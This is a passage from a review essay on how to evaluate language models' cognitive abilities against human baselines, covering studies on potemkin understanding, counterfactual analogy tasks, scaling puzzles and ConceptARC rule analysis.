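where *ξ* is the person's true level of the trait, *λ* is how strongly the question reflects it, *α* is a baseline and *ε* is noise. Psychologists estimate these numbers from a sample of the people for whom they are designing the test, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Before comparing a new group with the old one, they should check for measurement invariance. This holds when people with the same *ξ* have the same pattern of likely answers, whichever group they belong to. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the trait differs between the groups. Sühr and some of the same colleagues had reported in 2023 that language models' answers to personality questionnaires do not vary together in the way people's answers do.

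Similar average scores can hide differences in how answers are produced. In one reference sample, people's average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. Questionnaires reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am outgoing" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the first item and, after the reversal, 2 on the second. Its average of 3 is within this range of averages, so it looks like an ordinary person's score even though the model gave the same answer to every item.

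Sühr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tests written for machines. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law therefore raises a model's plain average, and they think it absurd to call that gain an increase in general intelligence. They object to treating the scores as measurements of a trait, but not to using such tests to rank models.

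By the same argument, an uncalibrated test can't show that a trait is absent either. The argument is strongest for traits like personality, which psychologists define by differences between people. It is weaker against a claim that a model can add, since a sum has the same answer for every population. The paper's title also goes further than the argument supports, because Sühr and colleagues accept that some human constructs may turn out to apply to machines. Their reasons support validating a human test before relying on it, and a test that passed would not need replacing.

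### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar worry into a formal argument. It argues that a short exam is enough to test a person's grasp of a concept with endless applications because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

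In the formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a rule that classifies every relevant piece of text, whether a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *c*, *H* is the set of interpretations that people can have, and *M* is the set that language models can have. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of them agrees with *c* everywhere. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations in *H*, and a model might have one outside *H* that matches *c* on every keystone question but is wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They conclude that keystones are valid tests of models if *M* = *H*.

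"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions as the keystones in its search for potemkins. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether an example fitted the concept, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

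The models got about 40% of both the production and editing tasks wrong. On production, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%. When judging examples, the models were wrong about 28% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues report this rate as 0.55 because they doubled the figures for this task so that 1 would mean guessing. The results improved only modestly when models had to judge some examples correctly, as well as define the concept correctly, to be credited with it.

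In two further experiments, models checked their own work. In the first, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then classified it in a separate query. The doubled rate of disagreement averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In the second, a model that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers, including some that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. The doubled rate averaged 0.62, so about 31% of the grades differed from the expected grade. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because it does not count cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake.

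All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their rates are not estimates for the models of late 2026. The formal argument doesn't depend on the rates.

### Whether the condition is chauvinist

A keystone test works for models as long as no interpretation in *M* passes it and goes wrong elsewhere, however strange the models' other errors are. Mancoridis and colleagues write that benchmarks are valid *only* if models' misunderstandings mirror human ones, but their formal result shows only that this condition, *M* = *H*, is sufficient. Treating it as necessary looks chauvinist, since it seems to require machines to be wrong in human ways before their right answers count. It is also a mistake, as two examples show. If every model understood haiku perfectly, *M* would contain only *c* and would differ from *H*, yet no test could mislead anyone. And if some models thought that a haiku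 had forty lines, which people don't think, asking for a definition would reveal the error.

With that correction, the condition isn't mechanistic chauvinism. An interpretation is a pattern of answers, regardless of the steps that produce it, so a model that arrived at *c* by a procedure no human uses would count as understanding the concept. The framework does forbid assuming that a guarantee based on facts about people also holds for a model, and the *Standards* forbid the same kind of assumption.

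Anthropofabulation is the more serious risk. The framework assumes that anyone who can define a concept properly can also use it, but many students can define a Nash equilibrium and fail to find one. Measuring how often people who define a concept correctly then misuse it would show how much of the gap is peculiar to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this concern qualitatively, with examples of failures they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some of these examples may be fair. In one, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. But rhyme depends on sound, and a text model receives chunks of spelling, so part of the failure may come from an auxiliary factor like the one behind the miscounted letters in "strawberry".

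### A policy of ignoring process

Some evaluators avoid these arguments by not considering how a system works. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what people can do mentally. One of its principles was to focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system could qualify without thinking or understanding in a humanlike way.

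The company's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), keeps this policy. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and focuses on what a system can accomplish, "not on how it does so". The researchers expect some aspects of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and machines to have some processes that humans lack. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty and report what percentage of people it outperforms. Those people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the machine. Comparing machines with real adults rather than an imagined ideal is a good safeguard against anthropofabulation.

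How a system produces its answers still matters indirectly. Burnell and colleagues want the test questions kept private, because a system that has seen the solutions may succeed without general intelligence. They also want tasks in varied formats, in case the quirks of one format raise or lower the scores. Both rules guard against particular ways of getting an answer without penalising a method for being unfamiliar.

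The policy is harder to follow for metacognition, one of the ten faculties, defined as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. A tester can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy without looking inside it. But to check whether the model knows how it adds, the tester has to find out how it adds. A tester who looked only at Claude's answer and explanation would have credited it with self-knowledge it didn't have.

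Other researchers want to stop using humans as the standard for AI altogether. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* which argues that the old focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI.

### Centaur and the evidence for a process claim

A claim about how a system produces its answers can't be judged without looking at that process. One such claim concerns Centaur, the model of human choices mentioned earlier. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. They presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* disputes this, using one experiment as its main example.

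In the two-step task, a player chooses between two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other's 30% of the time. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, each with a chance of giving treasure that drifts over time. People mix two strategies, which lead to different choices after a rocket goes to the other rocket's planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same rocket again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch to the rocket that usually goes to that planet.

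Researchers score a predictor by the probability it gave to each choice a person made. The penalty for a choice is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a lower average is better. The LAPITHS researchers compared Centaur's published score with those of five ordinary language models. They did not train these models on the task but gave them a document about its rewards to consult. The table also converts each penalty into the typical probability given to the person's choice.

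| Predictor | Average penalty | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the document (best of the five) | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the document (worst of the five) | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The LAPITHS researchers conclude that a system can come close to Centaur's fit even when there is no reason to think it works like a mind. Their comparison is rougher than it looks, because they used only 300 human decisions and estimated probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model. Their own control also weakens the result. When they removed information about the current trial's reward from the material the models could consult, Llama 4 Maverick's penalty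 rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, hardly better than chance, so much of the fit seems to have come from that information.

Their logical point doesn't depend on the experiment. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match human choices, so we should expect a good match whatever the mechanism. The same is true of some evidence that seems to be about process. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice accounted for 87% of the variance in how long people took to make it, against 75% for the original Llama. But people generally take longer over uncertain choices, so a model that has learned how often people choose each option will show this correlation without any information about how they decide.

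The LAPITHS researchers also scored Centaur's mechanism against what theories of human learning require. They gave Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure, and 0.42 for overall plausibility. Centaur met one of four requirements, which was to keep information available between the first choice and the reward. It failed the limited-memory requirement because it can consult the whole session, whereas people hold about three or four items in mind, a well-documented difference.

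Two of the other marks are less secure. The researchers gave Centaur zero for learning from each reward, because its internal numbers stay fixed during the task, and zero for planning, because it has no explicit representation of the rockets' routes. But a network can keep a running estimate in its temporary activity as it reads the history of a session, and it can represent a route without a labelled component. Researchers would have to examine that activity to settle whether Centaur does either. Denying that a model works as people do is also a claim about process, and it needs the same kind of evidence as asserting it.

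### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell, a computer scientist, presented six principles of evaluation at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, drawn from research with animals and infants. The first is to watch for one's own anthropomorphism. A photograph of a grinning monkey looks cheerful to most people, but in monkeys the expression signals terror.

The second is to doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and to design controls for other ways of producing the behaviour. Mitchell's examples include Hans and human babies. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill, and reported that the infants preferred a puppet that pushed it up to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The first group replied in 2015 that the second group's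 changes to the scenes had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. In Mitchell's account, nobody argues that babies are the wrong kind of thing to have social judgement.

Her third principle is to vary the test questions, as she and Martha Lewis did with letter puzzles. The fourth is to be curious about mechanisms, as her group was when it studied the rules behind models' answers. The fifth is to separate performance from competence. Babies under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Later psychologists argued that the babies may know this but forget the object or be unable to coordinate the search.

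The sixth is to analyse failures and publish negative results. If a model scores 88%, Mitchell would look closely at the other 12%. GPT-4, a model from 2023, made more mistakes when the correct output was text that was less likely to have appeared in its training data, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. A tester can find this clue to the mechanism without examining the model's internals.

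The only bias that Mitchell names in these principles is anthropomorphism. The fifth principle gives some protection against auxiliary oversight, but none of them covers what an evaluator should do on finding a mechanism that is merely strange. An evaluator can combine the second and third by working out where the strange mechanism ought to fail, writing questions that test those cases, and checking whether it does fail.

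## Experiments that change the test questions

Evaluators usually don't know a model's mechanism when they look for its weak points. They often take a test that the model does well on, alter the questions in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who has the ability, and see how far the score falls. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls the altered questions counterfactual tasks, because they depart from conditions that people usually assume. A puzzle might use an alphabet in a new order. The general procedure stays the same but the correct answers change, so remembered answers don't help. A model should score about as well as before unless its procedure suits only the usual conditions.

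The four models in that study, including GPT-4, did worse under the new conditions but still beat chance on most tasks. The paper concluded that their ability rested "at least in part" on behaviour that doesn't transfer. This is a weaker claim than saying the models had only memorised answers, which would not have let them beat chance.

Altered questions may also be harder than the originals, so researchers give both versions to people and compare the drop in their scores with the drop in the model's. But this controls only for difficulties that people and the model share. If the change adds a step that people take without noticing but the model often gets wrong, researchers will count those errors as a lack of the ability being tested.

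A larger drop for the model is therefore good evidence that whatever produced its first score doesn't fully carry over to the new questions. This weakens a claim of generality but doesn't identify the mechanism, because the score would drop if the model had memorised answers, and might also drop if it had a general rule but misread the new format. In *What is an “Abstract Reasoner”?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick revisited tests on which language models had done badly without special training. Retraining only a small set of parameters that encode the input could bring scores close to perfect, which suggests that reading the questions was a large part of the problem. The improvement didn't always transfer to other datasets, though, so it doesn't prove a general ability either.

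### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If `a b c d` changes to `a b c e`, what should `i j k l` change to? Most people answer `i j k m`. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 did better than the students on average and tended to have trouble with the same types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that models like GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without being directly trained to do so.

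But GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 of the alphabet's letters, or replaced it with a list of symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each problem. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with shuffled letters and worse still with symbols.

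Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could follow a new alphabet by asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly almost every time and the previous one at least 93% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making.

### Whether counting was the obstacle

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued that a shuffled alphabet adds a counting task. One of their problems uses an alphabet that begins `x y l k w b f z t` and later runs `j r q a h v g m`.

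Here `q a h v` changes to `q a h m`, and the solver has to change `k w b f` in the same way. The last letter of the first string moves two places, from v past g to m. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is `k w b t`.

GPT-4 had trouble working out positions in a list, which a person can do by running a finger along the alphabet. When Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, using distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time, worse than random guessing among those distances. Lewis and Mitchell's check could easily have missed this weakness, because it asked for a letter's neighbour, whereas discovering the rule requires measuring the distance between two letters.

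GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the shuffled problems. A version that could write and run small programs did about as well as people. It used code without being told to, and only to look up the positions of letters. When told not to run code, the same version scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code.

In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply, GPT-4 with code matched human performance but still made 50 errors on 120 problems. Nine of those errors were on the ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence with a jump of two places. In those nine, it assumed the jump was one place instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the jump and got the answer right.

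Another 23 of the 50 errors followed a valid rule that the testers hadn't intended. In one problem, `x k l y w` changes to `x y l k w`. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, which turns `h r q a j` into `j r q a h`. But swapping the second and fourth letters explains the example equally well and gives `h a q r j`. Answers of this kind also made up about 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined.

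The reply undermines the claim that GPT-4's drop shows a lack of analogical ability, but its evidence that GPT-4 has this ability comes from GPT-4 using a tool to run code. Millière and Rathkopf treat counting as an auxiliary factor and point out that people also have to keep track of places in the alphabet, though this may not limit their performance. A critic could answer that finding those places is part of seeing the analogy when the puzzle is about alphabetical order.

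Webb and colleagues accept that people don't solve these puzzles by writing code. They add that GPT-4 turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, which people also do.

### Drops that counting doesn't explain

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended their tests to digit matrices, another of the original tasks. The solver has to find the pattern in a three-by-three grid and fill in the one empty cell. The empty cell was originally always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random position, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. When asked, GPT-4 could identify the empty cell's location in all nine positions.

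The test didn't use a shuffled alphabet, so the counting explanation doesn't apply. Unfamiliar symbols weren't the cause either, since GPT-4 still scored 79.2% when symbols replaced the digits. One possible explanation is that a model trained to continue text is better at supplying the last item of a pattern than at filling a gap in the middle. That would be a limit of its method, and a tester who used only the original version would have missed it.

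The same paper also weakens the contrast between robust people and fragile machines, because people's accuracy fell sharply on harder problems. On the simplest letter-string problems, people got 75.4% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. When the problems had one extra complication, such as doubled letters or a reversed sequence, people got only 35.8% right and GPT-4 got 27.1%.

### Eight-year-olds and four models

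*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared models with adults and with children aged seven to nine. All three groups attempted short problems in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet, and then in an invented list of symbols: `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`. In the first Latin problem, `a b` changes to `a c`, so `g h` should change to `g i`. In the matching symbol problem, `* @` changes to `* %`, so `~ $` should change to `~ {`. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

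| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the models did at least as well as the children with the Latin alphabet, and all four did worse than the children with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues tested the counting explanation by asking the models for the letters or symbols one and two places before and after a given one. That explanation accounted for only some of the failures. Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well for all three lists, yet it still got worse at the analogies.

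The paper describes its results as adding to the evidence "that questions whether reasoning actually occurs in these LLMs". The table supports the narrower claim that these four models carried a rule over to new symbols less reliably than eight-year-olds did. The researchers capped each answer at ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models had no room to write out any reasoning first. All four models date from 2024, and their scores are weak evidence about 2026 models that reason at length before answering.

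Performance varied by task even among models of that period. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, describes another analogy experiment in which Claude 3 matched people while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did worse, but cautions that this was only one experimental setup.

### Giving people and models the same help

Unequal conditions can reverse a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the farmer whom the twins admire feeds are asleep." The speaker has to remember that "are" goes with "dogs," even though two other nouns and two other verbs come between them. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled such agreement better than language models.

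The people in that comparison had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few worked examples in each prompt, to match the help people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The examples may have taught the models something they didn't know, and the training may have done the same for the people. Once both have had similar help, the result no longer supports the claim that people have a grammatical ability the models lack. People and models may still use different methods.

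A comparison can also go wrong in how researchers obtain the model's answer. In Hu and Frank's experiment on grammar, described earlier, models often did better when the researchers read off probabilities than when they asked for a judgement. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives each word based on the words before it. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" begin with the same two words, whose probabilities cancel out, so the comparison mainly measures whether the model gives "has" or "have" a higher probability after "Every child".

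This is a direct test of sensitivity to grammar, but nobody can measure such probabilities in a person. Someone comparing a model with people therefore needs a human test that is similarly undemanding. For a user who wants a model to check essays, the explicit question is the better test, because a model that gives the right verb a higher probability but can't identify which sentence is wrong won't be much use.

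### Time to work out the answer

The analogy experiments also gave people more time than they gave the models. Lewis and Mitchell expected participants to spend 20 to 30 minutes on 14 letter-string problems. They ended the models' prompt with an open bracket and cut off the reply as soon as the model closed it, because they were checking a published claim about simple prompts. They left models trained to reason for later work.

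Requiring an immediate answer severely restricts a language model, because the model does only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it produces each token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that the usual type of model cannot solve many problems that need a long sequence of steps if it must answer immediately. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use them as input for the next ones, much as a student uses pen and paper. Longer working can therefore let a model solve a problem it would otherwise fail, as extra rounds of processing did in the glow-stick example.

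Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being asked. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, models did this only on request at the start of 2025, but most new ones later did it by default.

Results on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed to test abstraction, show how quickly a supposed incapacity can disappear. No entry in a 2024 contest reached the 84% needed for the prize. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. o3 used an estimated $5,000 of computation per puzzle, and its training also differed from that of the contest entries. A separate experiment with simpler puzzles, ConceptARC, tested whether such models find the intended rules.

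Writing out its reasoning improved GPT-4's results on the shuffled alphabets but left it well below people. Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that each of three later reasoning models had a "sweet spot" for the length of its reasoning. A failure under a tight limit is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a tester still has to show that the model succeeds when the limit is relaxed.

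It is debatable whether the extra working reveals an existing ability or supplies part of it. Someone who needs paper to multiply large numbers can still multiply them, but not in their head. When the claim is about what a system can do in practice, the tester can avoid the debate by stating how much working the system may use.

### A few small kiwis

Some changes only add an irrelevant detail to the question. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the unevenness of AI abilities, describes GSM-Symbolic, a study by researchers at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver who subtracts the five smaller ones gets 185.

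Every model in the study did substantially worse with such additions. It is hard to call this an auxiliary factor, because deciding which facts matter is a large part of solving a word problem. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may be following a pattern from school exercises, where nearly every number is needed.

Pupils learn to expect the same thing, however, so researchers would need to give the altered problems to people as well. The results also come from models of that time and don't show how a 2026 model would do. A retest would need new irrelevant details, since a newer model's training data may include the kiwi problem.

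### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in 2025, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models could solve small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size.

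One reply was that a model that must list every move can run out of permitted output even if it has the right procedure. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. This objection is strong for the largest puzzles but doesn't explain failures on puzzles whose solutions would have fitted within the limit.

Another reply was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, the rules make it impossible to get everyone across, so marking a model wrong on these puzzles shows nothing about its reasoning.

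Occasional slips would also make accuracy fall steeply as puzzles get longer. If a solver knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure and makes each move correctly with probability 0.999, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves. That is about 88% for 7 disks (127 moves), 36% for 10 disks (1,023 moves) and less than 2% for 12 disks (4,095 moves). A careful person with no way to check for mistakes would show the same pattern. A tester could distinguish slips from ignorance by looking at where the first wrong move occurs, or by asking for a short program that prints the moves.

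Researchers have found similar drops with other puzzles. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that models got 80–90% of four-by-four Sudoku grids right, but less than 10% of the usual nine-by-nine grids. A finished nine-by-nine grid has only 81 digits, so the length of the answer can't be the obstacle, although finding it may take many steps. GPT-5 scored 71.68% across the benchmark's hardest group of tasks. *seqBench* (2025), a test of long chains of reasoning, added results for GPT-5 after the model's release because it failed in the same pattern as earlier models.

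These results limit what one could claim about 2025 models on long problems. *BeyondBench* also takes the sudden drops to indicate that models lack the mechanisms for keeping track of a problem and backing out of dead ends. The scores alone don't establish that, because a model could have such mechanisms and use them unreliably. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from the model's working or its internal activity.

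### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that many people are wrong to find a single bizarre mistake more persuasive than any average score. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so they think nobody can rank all intelligent systems on a single scale.

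A mistake that no person would make shows that a system has a blind spot. It could show that the system ranked below people only if there were a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and expect a strange intelligence to combine superhuman performance with failures on tasks that look easy.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take one example from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Critics took this as proof that such networks hadn't learned the concepts, but a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the networks were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which don't show that the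 people they fool lack general intelligence.

The argument is convincing about isolated errors but, like the Moses example, it doesn't excuse a system that fails much of the time. The comparison with illusions is also imperfect. Psychologists have catalogued many illusions, and a person who doubts that two lines are equal can measure them, but a model's user often has no list of its blind spots and no warning when it reaches one.

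According to The Yale Review, a person's ability at one skill can often predict their ability at similar skills, but this isn't so for AI. Someone who can solve the kiwi problem will probably still solve it when an irrelevant remark is added, but the models in Apple's study were much less likely to do so.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel largely accept this. They say that enthusiasts cannot infer broad abilities from a high IQ score, just as sceptics cannot infer a general lack of intelligence from one strange failure. If a model's performance on one task is weak evidence of its performance on another, its failures do less to discredit its successes, but its successes also support fewer predictions. So a developer who claims that a model can handle a wide range of tasks has to test it on many kinds of task within that range.

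## Experiments that check the reason as well as the answer

A right answer to an altered question still doesn't show which rule produced it. Researchers can learn more by asking a model to state its rule along with its answer and judging the two separately. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles.

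Each ConceptARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers built the puzzles around 16 concepts, such as inside versus outside and same versus different. Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, which gives the 480 tasks in the study.

The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. They received the grids either as images or as arrays of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. In some runs they could write and run Python code. In an earlier study, people had attempted the same puzzles as images and described their rules for the ones they got right.

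The researchers sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended but correct, or incorrect. An intended rule captures the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended but correct rule fits all the example pairs without using that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. When four researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, each pair of researchers agreed on 84.8% of them on average, so some rules were hard to classify.

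### Two rules for one puzzle

In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and must answer with a single cell. One person's rule began "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input". Claude worked from numbers and had Python available. Its rule was to take the second smallest of the values that occur least often, or the only one if there was just one.

Claude's rule fits the examples and gives the right answer on the test grid, but two invented rows show where it would go wrong. With red as 2, yellow as 4 and orange as 7, the first row is `2 4 7`. Each value occurs once and the second smallest is 4, so Claude's rule picks yellow, which is also in the middle. Swapping the first two colours gives `4 2 7`. The middle colour is now red, but Claude's rule still picks yellow.

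The researchers classed the person's rule as intended and Claude's as unintended but correct. Grading only the answers would have given both full marks.

A bad rule can also give the right answer by luck. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, the only plausible answers were a cyan line along the top or one down the right-hand side, so a rule that ignored the direction of the shapes would be right about half the time.

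### Accuracy misleads in both directions

With text input and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. With tools it got 75.6%, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, versus about 7% of people's right answers.

The table shows how often each model drew the right grid and how often it stated the intended rule, as percentages of all 480 tasks. The models had tools in every case. The figures for intended rules with text are calculated from the study's separate breakdowns for right and wrong grids.

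| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

When the tasks were presented as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule. o3 was also far more accurate than Claude, although the two stated the intended rule about equally often. Claude lost some marks because of formatting rather than reasoning. In the runs without tools, its score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

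With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) similarly traced about 80% of failures on other visual puzzles of this type to errors in identifying objects. Such errors are an auxiliary factor if the claim is about abstract reasoning, but not if it is about solving puzzles from pictures. Poor vision may also have made the intended rules harder to find, since every model stated them less often with images than with text.

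### How far the comparison with people holds

The true gap between o3's 27% and people's 7% could be a good deal smaller than 20 points, because about 19% of the rules for people's right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, which is an extreme assumption, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

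People also saw colours where the models saw numbers, so only the models could sort the colours by numerical value. Beger and colleagues accept that people given numbers might take some of the same shortcuts, and say that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had treated high scores on the numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, so it was fair to check the rules behind those scores. This is a good answer to anyone who made that claim, but it doesn't show that people and models would still differ if they had the same input.

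When o3 worked from images, about 30% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, roughly the same as with text. So the numbers in the input are probably not the whole explanation for these rules. But this evidence is limited, because o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, and it produced only 140 correct grids from images.

People take shortcuts too. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to the original ARC puzzles. They used a language model to search for small changes to a correct program that would reproduce each wrong answer. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matched a program that picks the rightmost shape, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

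This method reproduced about half of the wrong answers from both people and models. Most of the reconstructed rules failed on at least one example. Rules that fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test accounted for 1.7% of the reconstructed human errors and 6.7% of those from Qwen3.5-27B, the best model tested, though the model's figure comes from a smaller set of puzzles. This agrees with the ConceptARC finding that models are more likely than people to settle on an unintended rule that fits every example.

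In other ways, the stronger models' errors looked quite human. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors using the reconstructed programs. The classifiers could recognise errors from models that were less accurate than people, but did not reliably beat chance on errors from the two models that were more accurate. However, the classifiers used only rough features of the programs, and people and models tended to fail on different puzzles.

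### Whether the stated rule was the one used

A model may state a rule it did not follow, as Claude did when it explained its own addition. Beger and colleagues therefore compared each stated rule with the grid the model gave alongside it. The two matched in over 90% of the cases they checked, for every model and both kinds of input.

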